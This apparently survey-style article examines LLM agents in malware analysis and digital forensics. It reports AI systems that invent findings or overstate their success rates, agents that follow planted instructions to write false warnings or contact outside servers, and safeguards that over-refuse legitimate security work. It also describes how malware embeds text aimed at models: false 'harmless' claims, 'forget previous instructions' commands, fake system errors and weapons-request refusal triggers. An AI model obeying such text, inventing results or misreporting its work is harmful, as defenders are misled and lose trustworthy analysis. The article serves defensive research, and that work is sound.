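In Nishizaka and colleagues' study, puzzles that few human teams solved were usually hard for the agents too. One exception was a program that hid a pipe puzzle, in which the player turns pieces to form a connected route, behind messages passed between processes. Only 2.1% of human teams solved it, but every agent did within 32 minutes. Agents also did well on programs that concealed other well-known logic puzzles. The researchers suspect that models, having seen such puzzles in training, recognise them in machine code more readily than people do.

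Another program ran on a modified version of an open-source runtime, with its instruction numbers shuffled. Some human teams found the relevant place by consulting the runtime's original source code. The agents worked from the binary alone, although the researchers had allowed network access for looking up technical references. They assumed the standard numbering, and all of them failed. These human rates are only a rough guide, because the teams may have used agents themselves.

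Basque and colleagues saw a similar divide with the older models in their study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For functions that implement well-known algorithms, models chose an accurate name 85% of the time and people 66%. For all other functions, models did so 57% of the time and people 65%. They call the first difference significant but report a p-value of 0.4, which is not significant. Either the p-value is a misprint or the result is weaker than they claim.

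This may be why the help benefited some people more than others. Novices understood nearly twice as much per minute with a model as without one, which brought them level with the experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly. With a model, they spent much less time on four functions with standard algorithms, but more than three times as long on two custom-designed functions.

People also make mistakes in their reports. Of the 96 explanations in the study, 20 described something in the program wrongly, and half of these came from participants who had a model's help. In three of the 20, the participant reported a vulnerability that did not exist. All three participants had help, which could be chance, but in each case the model had suggested the vulnerability. They had spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned and still believed it, which suggests that an invented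 finding is hard to disprove even for someone who looks closely.

Agents working alone sometimes invented nearly everything in their explanations. In the study by Doria and colleagues, 17 of the 90 ordinary runs scored zero. In 12 of these, the model made no more than two useful tool calls and then wrote a full explanation of a program it had hardly looked at. Only open-weight models did this, though Quarkslab's experience shows that stronger models can also invent findings. Doria and colleagues' scoring would have missed subtler inventions because it gave points for correct facts and deducted none for false ones. A high score therefore means that an agent found what the best people found, but not that everything else in its report was true.

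## How do agents perform on real malware and forensic evidence?

Real malware usually comes with only a label, unlike competition puzzles and SRE-Bench's synthetic malware, which have answer keys. Most studies of real malware therefore check only whether the agent's verdict matches the label. This shows how far an analyst could rely on the verdict but reveals little about whether the agent understood the program.

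### Verdicts on real malware

Microsoft tested its prototype Project Ire on two sets of files. The first contained public Windows drivers, with malicious ones from a database of drivers that attackers use to bypass security controls and harmless ones from Windows Update. The second contained nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were awaiting expert review.

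| Test set (Project Ire) | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Hard files awaiting an expert | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

About nine in ten of the hard files that Ire flagged as malicious were malware, but it found only a quarter of the malware in the set. The three figures imply that about 55% of the hard files were malicious, so Ire missed roughly 1,600 of them. About half of the files it did not flag were malware, only slightly less than the share in the whole set. An analyst could act on the files Ire flagged but could not skip a file just because Ire had not flagged it. Precision would be lower in a stream where malware is rarer.

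Microsoft doesn't report why the hard files were hard. Some may have been packed or obfuscated, and others may just have been unusual. The hard files were also newer than the models' training data, which may have included the public drivers. The fall in recall from 0.83 to 0.26 therefore doesn't measure the effect of anti-analysis techniques.

The good result on drivers doesn't show that Ire withstands such techniques either. If 40% of the malicious drivers were evasive, about the share that Maffia and colleagues found in Windows malware from 2020, Ire could have achieved that result by finding every ordinary one but fewer than 60% of the evasive ones. The same uncertainty affects any test that doesn't separate evasive malware from ordinary malware.

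Microsoft reports that for one sample from an advanced persistent threat (a skilled, long-running attack group), Ire was the first analyst at the company, human or machine, to make a case strong enough for automatic blocking. In another of its examples, a program that disables antivirus software, Ire mistook a function for an anti-debugging check. Ire's validator flagged the claim as unsupported, and a change to the decompiler rules later fixed the cause.

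These results date from August 2025, and newer ones don't seem to be public. A year later, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still listed the precision and recall for drivers but not the much lower recall on hard files.

Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, tested a simpler design without an agent loop. They decompiled each program with Ghidra, put the code into one prompt, and asked the model whether the program was malware. On Windows programs collected in 2017, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62%. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 260 of 330 harmless programs as malware. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning classifier trained on files from the same collection, reached 98.5%.

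The researchers then tested Gemini and XGBoost on 120 malware samples from 2025 and 28 harmless system files chosen because they resemble malware. Gemini found 71 of the malicious files. Extra training on 200 of the older programs raised this to 101, while XGBoost found 106. The researchers report that the retrained Gemini beat XGBoost on the newer files, but by their own counts XGBoost did better, with 88% of its verdicts correct compared with 83% for Gemini.

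The choice of samples makes these figures a poor measure of robustness. Chawla and Prasad could use only about 240 of the 428 older malware samples, because decompiled code often exceeded the models' input limits. A 187-kilobyte backdoor became about 2.5 megabytes of text. Obfuscation tends to lengthen code, so the limits may have excluded many of the samples hardest for the models to analyze.

*CyberSOCEval* (September 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models on malware analysis and reasoning about threat intelligence. It found gaps in the models' skills that limited their usefulness to security teams. It predates the models that now solve most of SRE-Bench, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

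### Telling real logs from fake ones

Security teams also spend much of their time on logs, which are records of activity on computers and network devices. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compares Anthropic and OpenAI models on a log-review task, using 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each model received the same 80,054 records in 20 formats, covering six hours on a company network, and searched them with ordinary command-line tools. It had to judge whether the logs were real and give a score from 0 (certainly real) to 100 (certainly synthetic).

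All the logs were synthetic. Talos produced them with its own generator but told the models they might be real. It chose this task because it requires the same tools and methods as an incident investigation and yields a single number.

Talos tested each combination in panels where the model played four roles: a threat hunter, a detection engineer, a network forensics analyst and an analyst of individual computers. A panel's score was the average of the four roles' scores, and a combination's score was the median of up to five panels. To measure consistency, Talos subtracted the lowest panel score from the median, because an unusually bad analysis matters more than an unusually good one.

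| Model and effort (Cisco Talos) | Median score | Range | Minutes per panel | Cost per panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | 34 | $55.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | 32 | $53.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | 25 | $38.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | 17 | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 81.50 | 80.25–88.75 | 12 | $15.24 |
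| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | 6 | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 66.00 | 63.00–69.25 | 28 | $18.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 65.00 | 53.00–76.00 | 5 | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | 3 | $0.39 |

A higher median didn't always mean more consistent scores. Sol's worst panel was 17 points below its median at high effort and 1.25 points below at medium effort.

More reasoning effort raised Sol's score overall, but not at every step. Terra scored one point higher at max effort than at low, and cost nearly eight times as much. Luna's score fell with every increase in effort. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from medium to high effort, then lost 9.5 at the next level.

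Talos doesn't explain these drops. With at most five panels per combination, some may be due to chance, although that is less likely for Luna's steady decline. The scoring may also contribute, because it measures how confidently a model called the logs synthetic, so a model that became more cautious after thinking longer would lose points. The test contained no real logs, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored 100. We therefore can't tell whether the high scorers were better at investigating or just more inclined to call any log synthetic.

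Higher effort also led to more runs without a usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the required output format at low and medium effort, but broke it in 15 of 29 attempts at max. Safeguards blocked 21 of 31 preliminary attempts with Claude Fable, including all eight at max effort, even though Cisco Talos used an account with relaxed restrictions for security professionals. Talos left Fable out of the comparison. In a later newsletter, it warned that refusals can stall an investigation and give an intruder time to finish.

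The test is also relevant to forged evidence, although Talos did not set out to study that. Across all combinations, the median score was 43 for the threat hunter role and between 31 and 35 for the other three, so a typical evaluation leaned towards accepting 80,000 fabricated records as real. An intruder would more likely alter a few entries in genuine logs. That would leave fewer clues, but the false entries may conflict with the genuine ones around them, so the models could be better or worse at detecting them.

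### Rebuilding an attack from incomplete logs

After an intrusion, investigators want to know how the attacker got in and what happened next. Blackard (2026), in *From Alert to Evidence*, a paper from the security training organisation SANS, notes that many AI tools only summarise alerts, which is rarely enough for an investigation. Methods for grading tools that do more are still immature. The judges of a 2026 SANS contest for autonomous forensic agents had to devise their own checks because no grading scheme existed. The fourth-placed agent had a recall of 98.6% on a test with 552 attacks, but recall does not account for false alarms.

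*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 recorded incidents. The agent had to list the attacker's actions in order and cite log records for each. Each incident had three versions: a clean one with the core evidence, a noisy one with harmless or distracting activity added, and a raw one with a broader portion of the original logs.

The best of six model configurations got 39.6% of the 849 steps fully right, which required finding the evidence, using it and putting the step in the correct place. Finding evidence was often easier than using it correctly. On average, GPT-5.5 found 84.5% of the relevant records but cited only 61.9%, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout found 72.0% and cited 34.1%. The small models mostly failed to use what they had found, while the stronger ones more often put the steps in the wrong order.

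DiagChain provides clean, noisy and raw logs of the same incidents, so it is close to a matched test of how well agents cope with clutter. On incidents with at least 16 steps, GPT-5.5 found evidence for 94% of the steps with the clean logs, 85% with the noisy ones and 72% with the raw ones. When Liu and colleagues raised GLM-5.2's limit from 15 to 25 turns, the model found more evidence but ordered it less reliably and used 40% more tokens.

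DiagChain adds ordinary activity but doesn't test false timestamps. These could plausibly make the stronger models perform considerably worse, since those models already had trouble with the order of events.

Real logs also have gaps. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the security team of a large internet company, where 11.4% of the cases lacked log data that the investigation needed. Some of the data had expired or never reached the logs, and attackers had erased some of it. Conventional tracing systems follow recorded links from an alert back to the attacker's point of entry, so they stop when a link is missing.

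SherAgent, which runs on DeepSeek-V3.1, widens its search when this happens and looks for connections in file names and command lines. In one case, Python had contacted a malicious address, but the record of Python running the script was missing. A command line showed that the script was a renamed text file, and SherAgent traced that file to a download.

The researchers compared SherAgent with the company's existing LLM system and with DepImpact, a conventional tracing system. The ranges cover three runs.

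| System (Li and colleagues) | Solved, logs incomplete (of 125) | Solved, logs complete (of 50) | Claimed to solve an unsolvable case (of 25) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DepImpact | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Existing LLM system | 65–74 | 37–41 | 17–22 |
| SherAgent | 110–113 | 48–50 | 2–3 |

SherAgent's average success rate was 99% with complete logs and 90% with gaps in the logs, compared with 77% and 55% for the existing system. DepImpact's perfect score on complete logs overstates its accuracy, because it was counted as successful even when it returned wrong entry points along with the right one. The logs with gaps also came from different incidents than the complete logs, so the lower success rates may partly reflect harder cases.

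The last column matters most for deleted evidence. If the decisive record is gone, the correct answer may be that nobody can tell how the attacker got in. The existing system usually named an entry point anyway. Li and colleagues picked these 25 cases because that system had already claimed to solve them, so its overall rate of false claims is probably lower than in this sample. But a manual audit in January 2026 found that the system succeeded in only 64.7% of investigations, well below its self-reported rate.

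SherAgent's results are encouraging for logs with accidental gaps. But an attacker who deletes logs deliberately will try to remove the most informative records, and Li and colleagues don't report results for deliberate deletion separately. The attacker also chooses many of the file names and commands that SherAgent uses to bridge a gap, so a misleading name could hide a connection or suggest a false one.

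An agent can also name the right event without a record to support it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two models reconstruct 64 episodes from the logs of an AI agent in a simulated bank. They varied which evidence the models could see and scored supported findings separately from correct guesses. Both models produced more supported findings when the logs explicitly identified the record each citation referred to.

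### Altered and planted evidence

Falsifying timestamps and deleting log entries are among the oldest anti-forensic methods, but published measurements of how they affect agents are hard to find. Researchers often leave tampering out of scope. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), which presents an LLM-based intrusion detector, assumes that the logs are intact and cites five earlier investigation papers for the same assumption. It recommends tamper-evident logging against attackers skilled enough to alter logs.

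In *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at the hacking conference DEF CON 34, Wilson describes a triage agent and sorts tampered evidence into four types. In a conference talk, *AI Can Write the Report. But Can It Validate the Evidence?*, Lyu (2026) describes giving an agent a phone investigation with an easily misinterpreted timestamp to see whether it would trust a forensic tool's reading or check it. The experiment tested interpretation in a single case, so it can't show how often agents accept a forged time.

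Planted text has received more attention, probably because it is easy to add. Kim, Kim and Min (2026) tested a GPT-4o-based system that sorted 300 synthetic messages into suspicious and normal almost perfectly. They then made 9,000 variants with added text meant to steer the verdict, and the system gave the verdict the attacker wanted in 31.3% of them.

The planted text made a normal message look suspicious in 54.1% of cases, but made a suspicious one look normal in only 8.5%. With this system, an attacker could more easily have framed someone or overloaded the examiners with false leads than hidden evidence. Prompting the model to treat the evidence as untrusted data cut the overall rate to 0.6%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the abstract describes no attempt to adapt the attacks to the defence.

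In tests of GPT-4o-mini on logs containing planted text, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that summarisation was the most vulnerable task. Direct commands to ignore its instructions had no effect when the model classified log entries, but text that gave it a new role or a false context could still mislead it.

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) put misleading notes on disk images (complete copies of a storage device). A small model, Gemma 4 12B, examined the images through the forensic program Autopsy. In the first demonstration, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that mislabeled the animals and was written to look like the output of an image classifier. When asked whether there were any pictures of rhinoceroses, the agent said no and cited the note.

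In one of the other two demonstrations, the agent followed planted instructions to write a false warning about the evidence to the examiner's computer. In the other, it followed instructions to contact an outside server, which could alert a suspect. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the instructions to contact the server were an attack, but the agent still followed them. It could take both actions only because the examiner had given it extra tools.

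These were single runs, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often. In wider testing, the agent often didn't open the note, and the notes misled larger models less often. The researchers have not yet tested the large commercial models. The photograph test combined a false claim with an instruction, so it doesn't show which one misled the model.

The agent could not have checked the note against the photographs, because its connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. When Breitinger and colleagues added a tool that let the model see images, Gemma 4 12B identified the animals correctly and pointed out that the note contradicted the pictures. The other model they tried still failed with the tool.

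## What text aimed at models has been found in real malware?

Researchers wrote the misleading notes and messages in those forensic experiments. Malware authors have written their own since at least January 2025, and security companies have described several cases in detail. The companies mostly studied the malware without testing the text on a model, so their reports document what attackers tried but are only weak evidence of whether it worked.

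Malware authors have used text aimed at models in three main ways. Some assert that the file is harmless. Others imitate messages from the analysis system to mislead the model about its own situation, for example by indicating that its tools have failed. Others try to trigger a refusal, usually by including a request about weapons. A single campaign can use all three.

### FRUITSHELL and its copies

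The earliest known case is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that lets an attacker run commands remotely on a Windows computer. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a Cisco Talos survey (Fetterman, 2026), describes a two-line comment at the top of the script. The comment, addressed to any language model, states that the script is harmless, needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers, though nothing in the script generates them. Windows skips comments when it runs a script, so the text has no effect on the attack. The script is available in a public GitHub repository, and Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were using it.

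Anyone who reads the code can see that the comment is false. It could work only on a model that accepts the author's description or stops reading early.

In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found its comment aimed at models, copied word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. None of them was a variant of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL. The copying doesn't show that the comment worked, because pasting it in takes almost no effort and an attacker usually can't see how a defender's model responded to it.

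### A prototype that failed

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author had named it Skynet. It checks for virtual machines, tries to read the user's private login key and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. Check Point suspected it was an experiment or an unfinished component because it only prints the collected data to the screen and doesn't send it anywhere.

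FRUITSHELL's comment mainly makes a false claim. Skynet's text also contains commands for the model to forget its previous instructions, take on an unrelated task and reply that it has detected no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis.

Check Point could only guess at the malware author's motive, suggesting practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. It called Skynet the first attempt of its kind, apparently unaware of FRUITSHELL. It expected many more, arguing that AI analysis would lead to hundreds of evasion techniques, as sandboxes had.

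### The Hades packages

A year later, such text turned up in a large campaign against software developers. The security company Socket found 23 malicious package versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, shortly after reporting 37 others. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, some were altered versions of real bioinformatics tools, and others had names that a developer might type by mistake. The campaign's JavaScript program, part of a malware family called Hades, steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers and from the systems that build their software. The attackers can use a stolen key to publish more malicious packages.

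The JavaScript file opens with a long comment that combines fake system instructions with content on forbidden subjects, and the obfuscated malware follows. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the comment states that no safety rules apply and then requests help with biological and nuclear weapons. Socket believes the attackers wanted the model to refuse before reaching the malware, which could happen if a scanner feeds the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. The text might also confuse the model, fill its context or lead it to a premature verdict.

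Socket says these effects could occur in badly designed pipelines, but that pattern-matching rules, deobfuscation and behavioural detection still work. The antivirus company ESET mentions another text from the same broader campaign, a prompt instructing any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. ESET credits the security company StepSecurity with finding it.

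Zscaler dates the first planted text in the PyPI packages to 8 June 2026, but it is hard to say who was responsible. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* connects the packages to Mini Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm from the group TeamPCP. However, Zscaler notes that the worm's source code became public under an open licence, so someone else could have reused it.

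One informal test suggests that the refusal trigger worked. A user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file, and the chat paused. Tom's Hardware calls this unscientific, and the planted comment may not have caused the pause. Fable's safeguards also blocked most attempts in Cisco Talos's log-review test, although nobody had designed those logs to cause refusals. Submitting the same file without the comment would have tested whether the comment caused the pause.

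### Fake system messages in macOS.Gaslight

*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, analyzes a Mac backdoor that steals browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the backdoor belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's detection rule for the file belongs to a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean malware.

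The program contains about 3.5 kilobytes of text with 38 fake system messages. They include reports of insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures, as well as false warnings about security flaws. The author formatted the text to resemble the markers that an agent's software uses to separate a sample's contents from the agent's instructions. SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted an agent to abort, shorten or refuse the analysis.

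Fake error messages are more plausible than a claim about prime numbers, because an agent also receives real ones, for example when a tool crashes, and they arrive in the same sequence of tokens as the sample's contents. An agent that believes the fake messages may stop early without forming any false belief about the program. Comparing its report with the code might then reveal omissions but no errors.

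The messages are much more elaborate than those in the earlier cases, but the program uses few conventional anti-analysis techniques. SentinelLABS studied it without running it and reports no test of the messages on a model. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless includes an AI-generated summary that presents the malware author's apparent intention as a result, saying that the malware causes agents to misinterpret or abort their analysis. The program doesn't need to fool a model to steal passwords, and can do so on any computer where nothing stops it.

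### GuardBreaker

ESET found a simpler refusal trigger in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The trigger is a comment containing a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, and ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that fetches further malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) covered the find on 31 August.

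ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among the target's defences. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether analysis tools such as IDA were running, so the group does plan for analysts. But the comment is weaker evidence of planning than those checks, because writing it takes little effort and no knowledge of the target. ESET doesn't name any model that the comment fooled.

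| Case | Reported by | Suspected actor | Aim of the text | Evidence from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL, January 2025 | Google, Fetterman | None named; the script is public on GitHub | Assert that the file is harmless | Part of the Talos survey |
| Skynet, June 2025 | Check Point Research | Unknown | Override instructions and obtain a clean verdict | Failed on two models |
| Hades packages, June 2026 | Socket | Possibly TeamPCP | Imitate system instructions and cause a refusal | One user's chat paused |
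| macOS.Gaslight, June 2026 | SentinelLABS | Aligned with North Korea | Imitate error messages | None reported |
| GuardBreaker, August 2026 | ESET | UAC-0099, aligned with Russia | Cause a refusal | None reported |

ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that fits none of the three aims. Its main file repeated a short, harmless phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window. The phrase contained no false claim, command or forbidden subject, so a scanner looking for these would have found nothing.

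### How a refusal can become a clean result

A refusal trigger exploits a model's safeguards against misuse to block malware analysis. When an analyst asks what a script does, a comment in the script requesting weapon instructions enters the same prompt. A safeguard that responds to the topic regardless of its source will stop the analysis, leaving the code below the comment unexamined.

The harm then depends on the software around the model. If the software records that it has no verdict, it can send the file to a person. But if its programmer assumed that the model would always answer, the software may search the reply for a warning, find none and let the file through. The log would then list the file as clean although no model had examined it. Tom's Hardware imagines a similar outcome for a developer who casually asks a chatbot whether a new package is safe.

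No published case includes a security product that made this mistake, but ESET advises businesses to find out what their tools do after a refusal and to treat missing output as a reason for further checks. In a pipeline that does so, a refusal trigger may draw attention to the malware. An installation script has no ordinary reason to mention nuclear weapons, so a person who opens the file will be suspicious at once.

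Text meant to stop a model from analyzing malware doesn't have to concern a dangerous subject. SentinelLABS mentions that leaked code from the Shai-Hulud worm contained a special string associated with Anthropic, which the worm's author had included to stop Claude Code from analyzing it.

### Should defenders get looser safeguards?

Models also refuse security teams' requests when nobody has planted a trigger. Cisco Talos argues in its newsletter that these refusals erode one of the defenders' main advantages, which is that they need to detect an attacker at only one step of an attack. If the model refuses at that step, they may lose their chance to detect the attacker.

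Talos accepts safeguards but wants security teams to control them. Each team would set the limits in its own agent software according to the threats it faces, and could lift a particular safeguard temporarily, with approval from someone in authority. An outside provider applies the same policy to everyone and can't know that an investigation is under way.

SRE-Bench's results support the complaint, since GPT-6-Astra, the best model on protected programs, often refused. A slightly weaker model that always answers may be more useful to an analyst with a suspicious file.

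The case for keeping safeguards is that attackers use the same models as defenders. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), also published by Talos, examines prompts from attackers' own computers, which were running commercial tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Attackers who claimed a legitimate purpose often got help, although nobody had verified the claim. A malware author trying to improve a program may ask the same question about how it avoids detection as a defender trying to catch it. A provider that relaxed its rules for anyone who claimed to be an analyst would also relax them for criminals who made the same claim.

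Providers therefore try to loosen the rules only for selected security customers, as OpenAI planned to do through its Daybreak programme. Fable still blocked most of Talos's log reviews, even though Talos had an account of this kind. An attacker who stole a vetted analyst's login might also get the looser rules. Hades collects the configuration files of AI developer tools along with other credentials.

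Refusal triggers are a poor argument for or against looser rules for malware analysis, because they mostly have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The Hades comment and GuardBreaker both raise weapons of mass destruction. Malware analysts don't need help with nuclear weapons, so an access programme for them has no reason to permit it. They need a model that recognises that the request came from the file and continues with the original task. Removing the safeguard wouldn't ensure this, because a model that mistakes the comment for the user's request might start answering it instead of analysing the script. The number of refusals that ordinary malware causes without any planted text is a better argument for looser rules.

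### How common is such text?

Fetterman's survey, published in October 2026, counts 84 distinct samples from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The last three names don't match any of the cases above, but security companies often give the same malware different names, so there may be some overlap. The total is tiny for 19 months, given that VirusTotal receives over two million samples a day.

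Talos found the samples with its own research tool. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Introducing CAIRN* that the tool searches existing records about files, including extracted strings, sandbox observations and antivirus labels, without opening the files themselves. It has up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. The count of 84 is a minimum because it excludes any sample whose text doesn't appear in those records.

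For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI. It found 12 of them on the computers that the company's software protects. The rest were mostly demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product.

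This count covers much more than text aimed at models. Unit 42 included programs that a model may have helped to write and cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Most of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably used a language model. Unit 42 doesn't describe planted text in any of the five families it found, so there may have been no files with such text on its customers' computers.

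The figure is also older than its publication date, because the data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Skynet appeared on VirusTotal and a year before Hades and Gaslight. Since then, UAC-0099 has used a refusal trigger against a real target, and Hades's developers have put theirs in packages that any Python developer could install. Even a small number of samples can reach many organisations. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50.

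### Is such text always detectable?

Text aimed at a model has to be plaintext when it enters the prompt, because a model can't follow an instruction it can't read, but it may be encrypted in the original file. Malware authors commonly encrypt strings, as Skynet's author did with most of the strings in that program, and analysis agents routinely decrypt them. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect text aimed at a model because it has to be plaintext. However, a check of only the original file would miss text that is decrypted later, so defenders also have to check the output of the agent's tools.

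The Talos survey can't settle the question, because the tool found the 84 samples by searching for readable text and would probably have missed any that contradicted the claim.

Readable text can also go unnoticed. Anyone who extracted the strings from macOS.Gaslight could read its fake messages, but a month after the file was uploaded to VirusTotal, none of the static antivirus engines there detected it. Apple's rule recognised the file by its hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so changing a single byte would evade the rule. The engines may not have been checking for text aimed at models. Defenders who ran a detector for such text could have found the messages.

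A detector also has to tell planted text from ordinary text. The FRUITSHELL comment is easy to find because nine other scripts contain exactly the same words. New wording is harder to detect, and some misleading text isn't addressed to a model. Santos-Grueiro's example, the string "credential_dump_enabled", contains no instruction and doesn't mention AI.

Searching more broadly would produce false alarms, because many legitimate programs now contain prompts and the addresses of AI services. For this reason, Talos's tool at its first level treats such strings only as a sign that a file is related to AI, and it looks for suspicious combinations before going further. Fetterman's claim is therefore most convincing for text that openly addresses an analysis system, which is what Talos set out to find.

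### How often does it work?

Talos also tested the techniques on models. The best ones steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which Fetterman calls inconsistent. This is much stronger evidence that text from real malware can influence a model than a single paused chat is. It also fits Check Point's failed attempt, since an attack that works a third of the time will often fail in a small test.

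The 35% figure applies only to the best techniques, so the average across everything Talos tested must be lower. If Talos picked those techniques after seeing the results, some may also have done well by chance. The figure is a share of test runs, not of attacks, and a file that misleads the model may still trigger an antivirus rule or show malicious behavior in a sandbox.

What Talos's result means in practice depends on which models Talos tested, what instructions they had and which outcomes Talos counted as favourable to the attacker. A refusal, a milder verdict and a clean verdict could all count, but their consequences would differ in a pipeline that sends refusals to a person.

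How much repeated analysis helps also depends on where the inconsistency comes from. If the text had an independent 35% chance of misleading the model on each run, it would succeed on all three of three runs only about 4% of the time. A team could then analyze each file three times and investigate whenever the runs disagreed. But the same average could come from text that nearly always misleads some models and never misleads others, in which case repeating the analysis with a vulnerable model would help very little.

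Models often miss malware even when nobody has tried to mislead them, as Project Ire did, so when a model misses a file containing planted text, the text may not be the cause. Only testing the model on the same files without the text could show how much difference it made.

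## How often does misleading content succeed in controlled tests?

In July 2026, Santos-Grueiro built a benchmark, RARE-Bench, that compares models' answers about the same programs with and without planted content. In its main test, planted text led two models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. Elastic Security Labs planted text for a different model and had no success. These results are compatible because success depends on the model, the task and how the software presents the text.

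### Three versions of each program

RARE stands for "representation-confusion attacks in reverse engineering". In such an attack, a tool correctly extracts content from a binary, but the model then gives that content a role it shouldn't have, for example by following it as an instruction.

The benchmark consists of harmless C programs, such as configuration file parsers, compiled for Linux. Each program comes in three kinds of version. The clean version has no additions. The adversarial version contains something meant to mislead, such as a changed string, function name or log entry. The control version has harmless additions in similar places.

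A script runs the versions on the same inputs and checks that they print the same output, exit the same way and have the same side effects. Since the program's behaviour hasn't changed, if a model consistently reaches a different conclusion about the adversarial version, the cause must be some other difference in what the model was shown.

The script checks only the chosen inputs, so the versions might behave differently on others. Compiling the additions shifts other parts of the file, and the altered versions differ from the clean one in roughly 2,900 to 6,700 bytes. The experiment therefore compares everything the tools display about each version rather than a single string.

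### Three ways to misuse a correct observation

In *authority confusion*, the model treats text in the sample as an instruction. For example, a string in the program might look like an analyst's note that recommends skipping the network checks. The model fails if it skips the checks because of the note, but not if it only quotes the note.

In *evidence confusion*, the model treats repeated views of one item as independent proof. For example, it might confirm that a program steals credentials because three tools all show the string "credential_dump_enabled".

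In *tainted-state promotion*, the model reuses a stored guess as an established fact. For example, an earlier note may contain a guess that a program belongs to a certain malware family, and a later report could list that family as confirmed even though nobody has found new evidence.

For each adversarial program, the benchmark defines a target, which is the false claim or unsafe action that the planted content should produce. The effect of the content is the difference between two probabilities:

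$$\Delta = P(\text{target affirmed} \mid \text{adversarial}) - P(\text{target affirmed} \mid \text{clean})$$

### An exploratory study with many unresolved answers

Santos-Grueiro first made 11,520 calls to four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The study used 30 programs, three analysis tasks and four ways of presenting the material, three of which added protection.

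Without protection, the models affirmed the target in 35 of 437 adversarial responses (8.0%) and in 18 of the 437 matching clean ones (4.1%). The difference is 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 9.6, so the planted content may have had no effect. In 13 of the pairs, the model affirmed the target only for the clean program.

These figures leave out most of the data. The study collected 5,760 adversarial responses across all four presentations but could score only 1,778 of them (31%) together with their clean partners. In the other pairs, at least one answer lacked the field where the target would have appeared or didn't make clear whether the model accepted the target. Santos-Grueiro wrote the list of targets after collecting the responses, which probably explains why so many answers don't address them. The unresolved answers don't count as safe, and the true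 effect could be larger or smaller than 3.9 points.

The automatic scorer seems accurate when it reaches a decision. A human reader labelled 120 responses without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with every decision the scorer had made. But the reader could tell whether the model had accepted the target in 116 responses, and the scorer had reached a decision on only 65 of those.

### The held-out test

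For the main test, Santos-Grueiro used 20 new programs and fixed the targets, prompts and scoring rules before collecting any responses. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analyzed every program, giving 40 cases. The prompt mixed the program's text with the rest of the material, and no software restricted what the models could propose.

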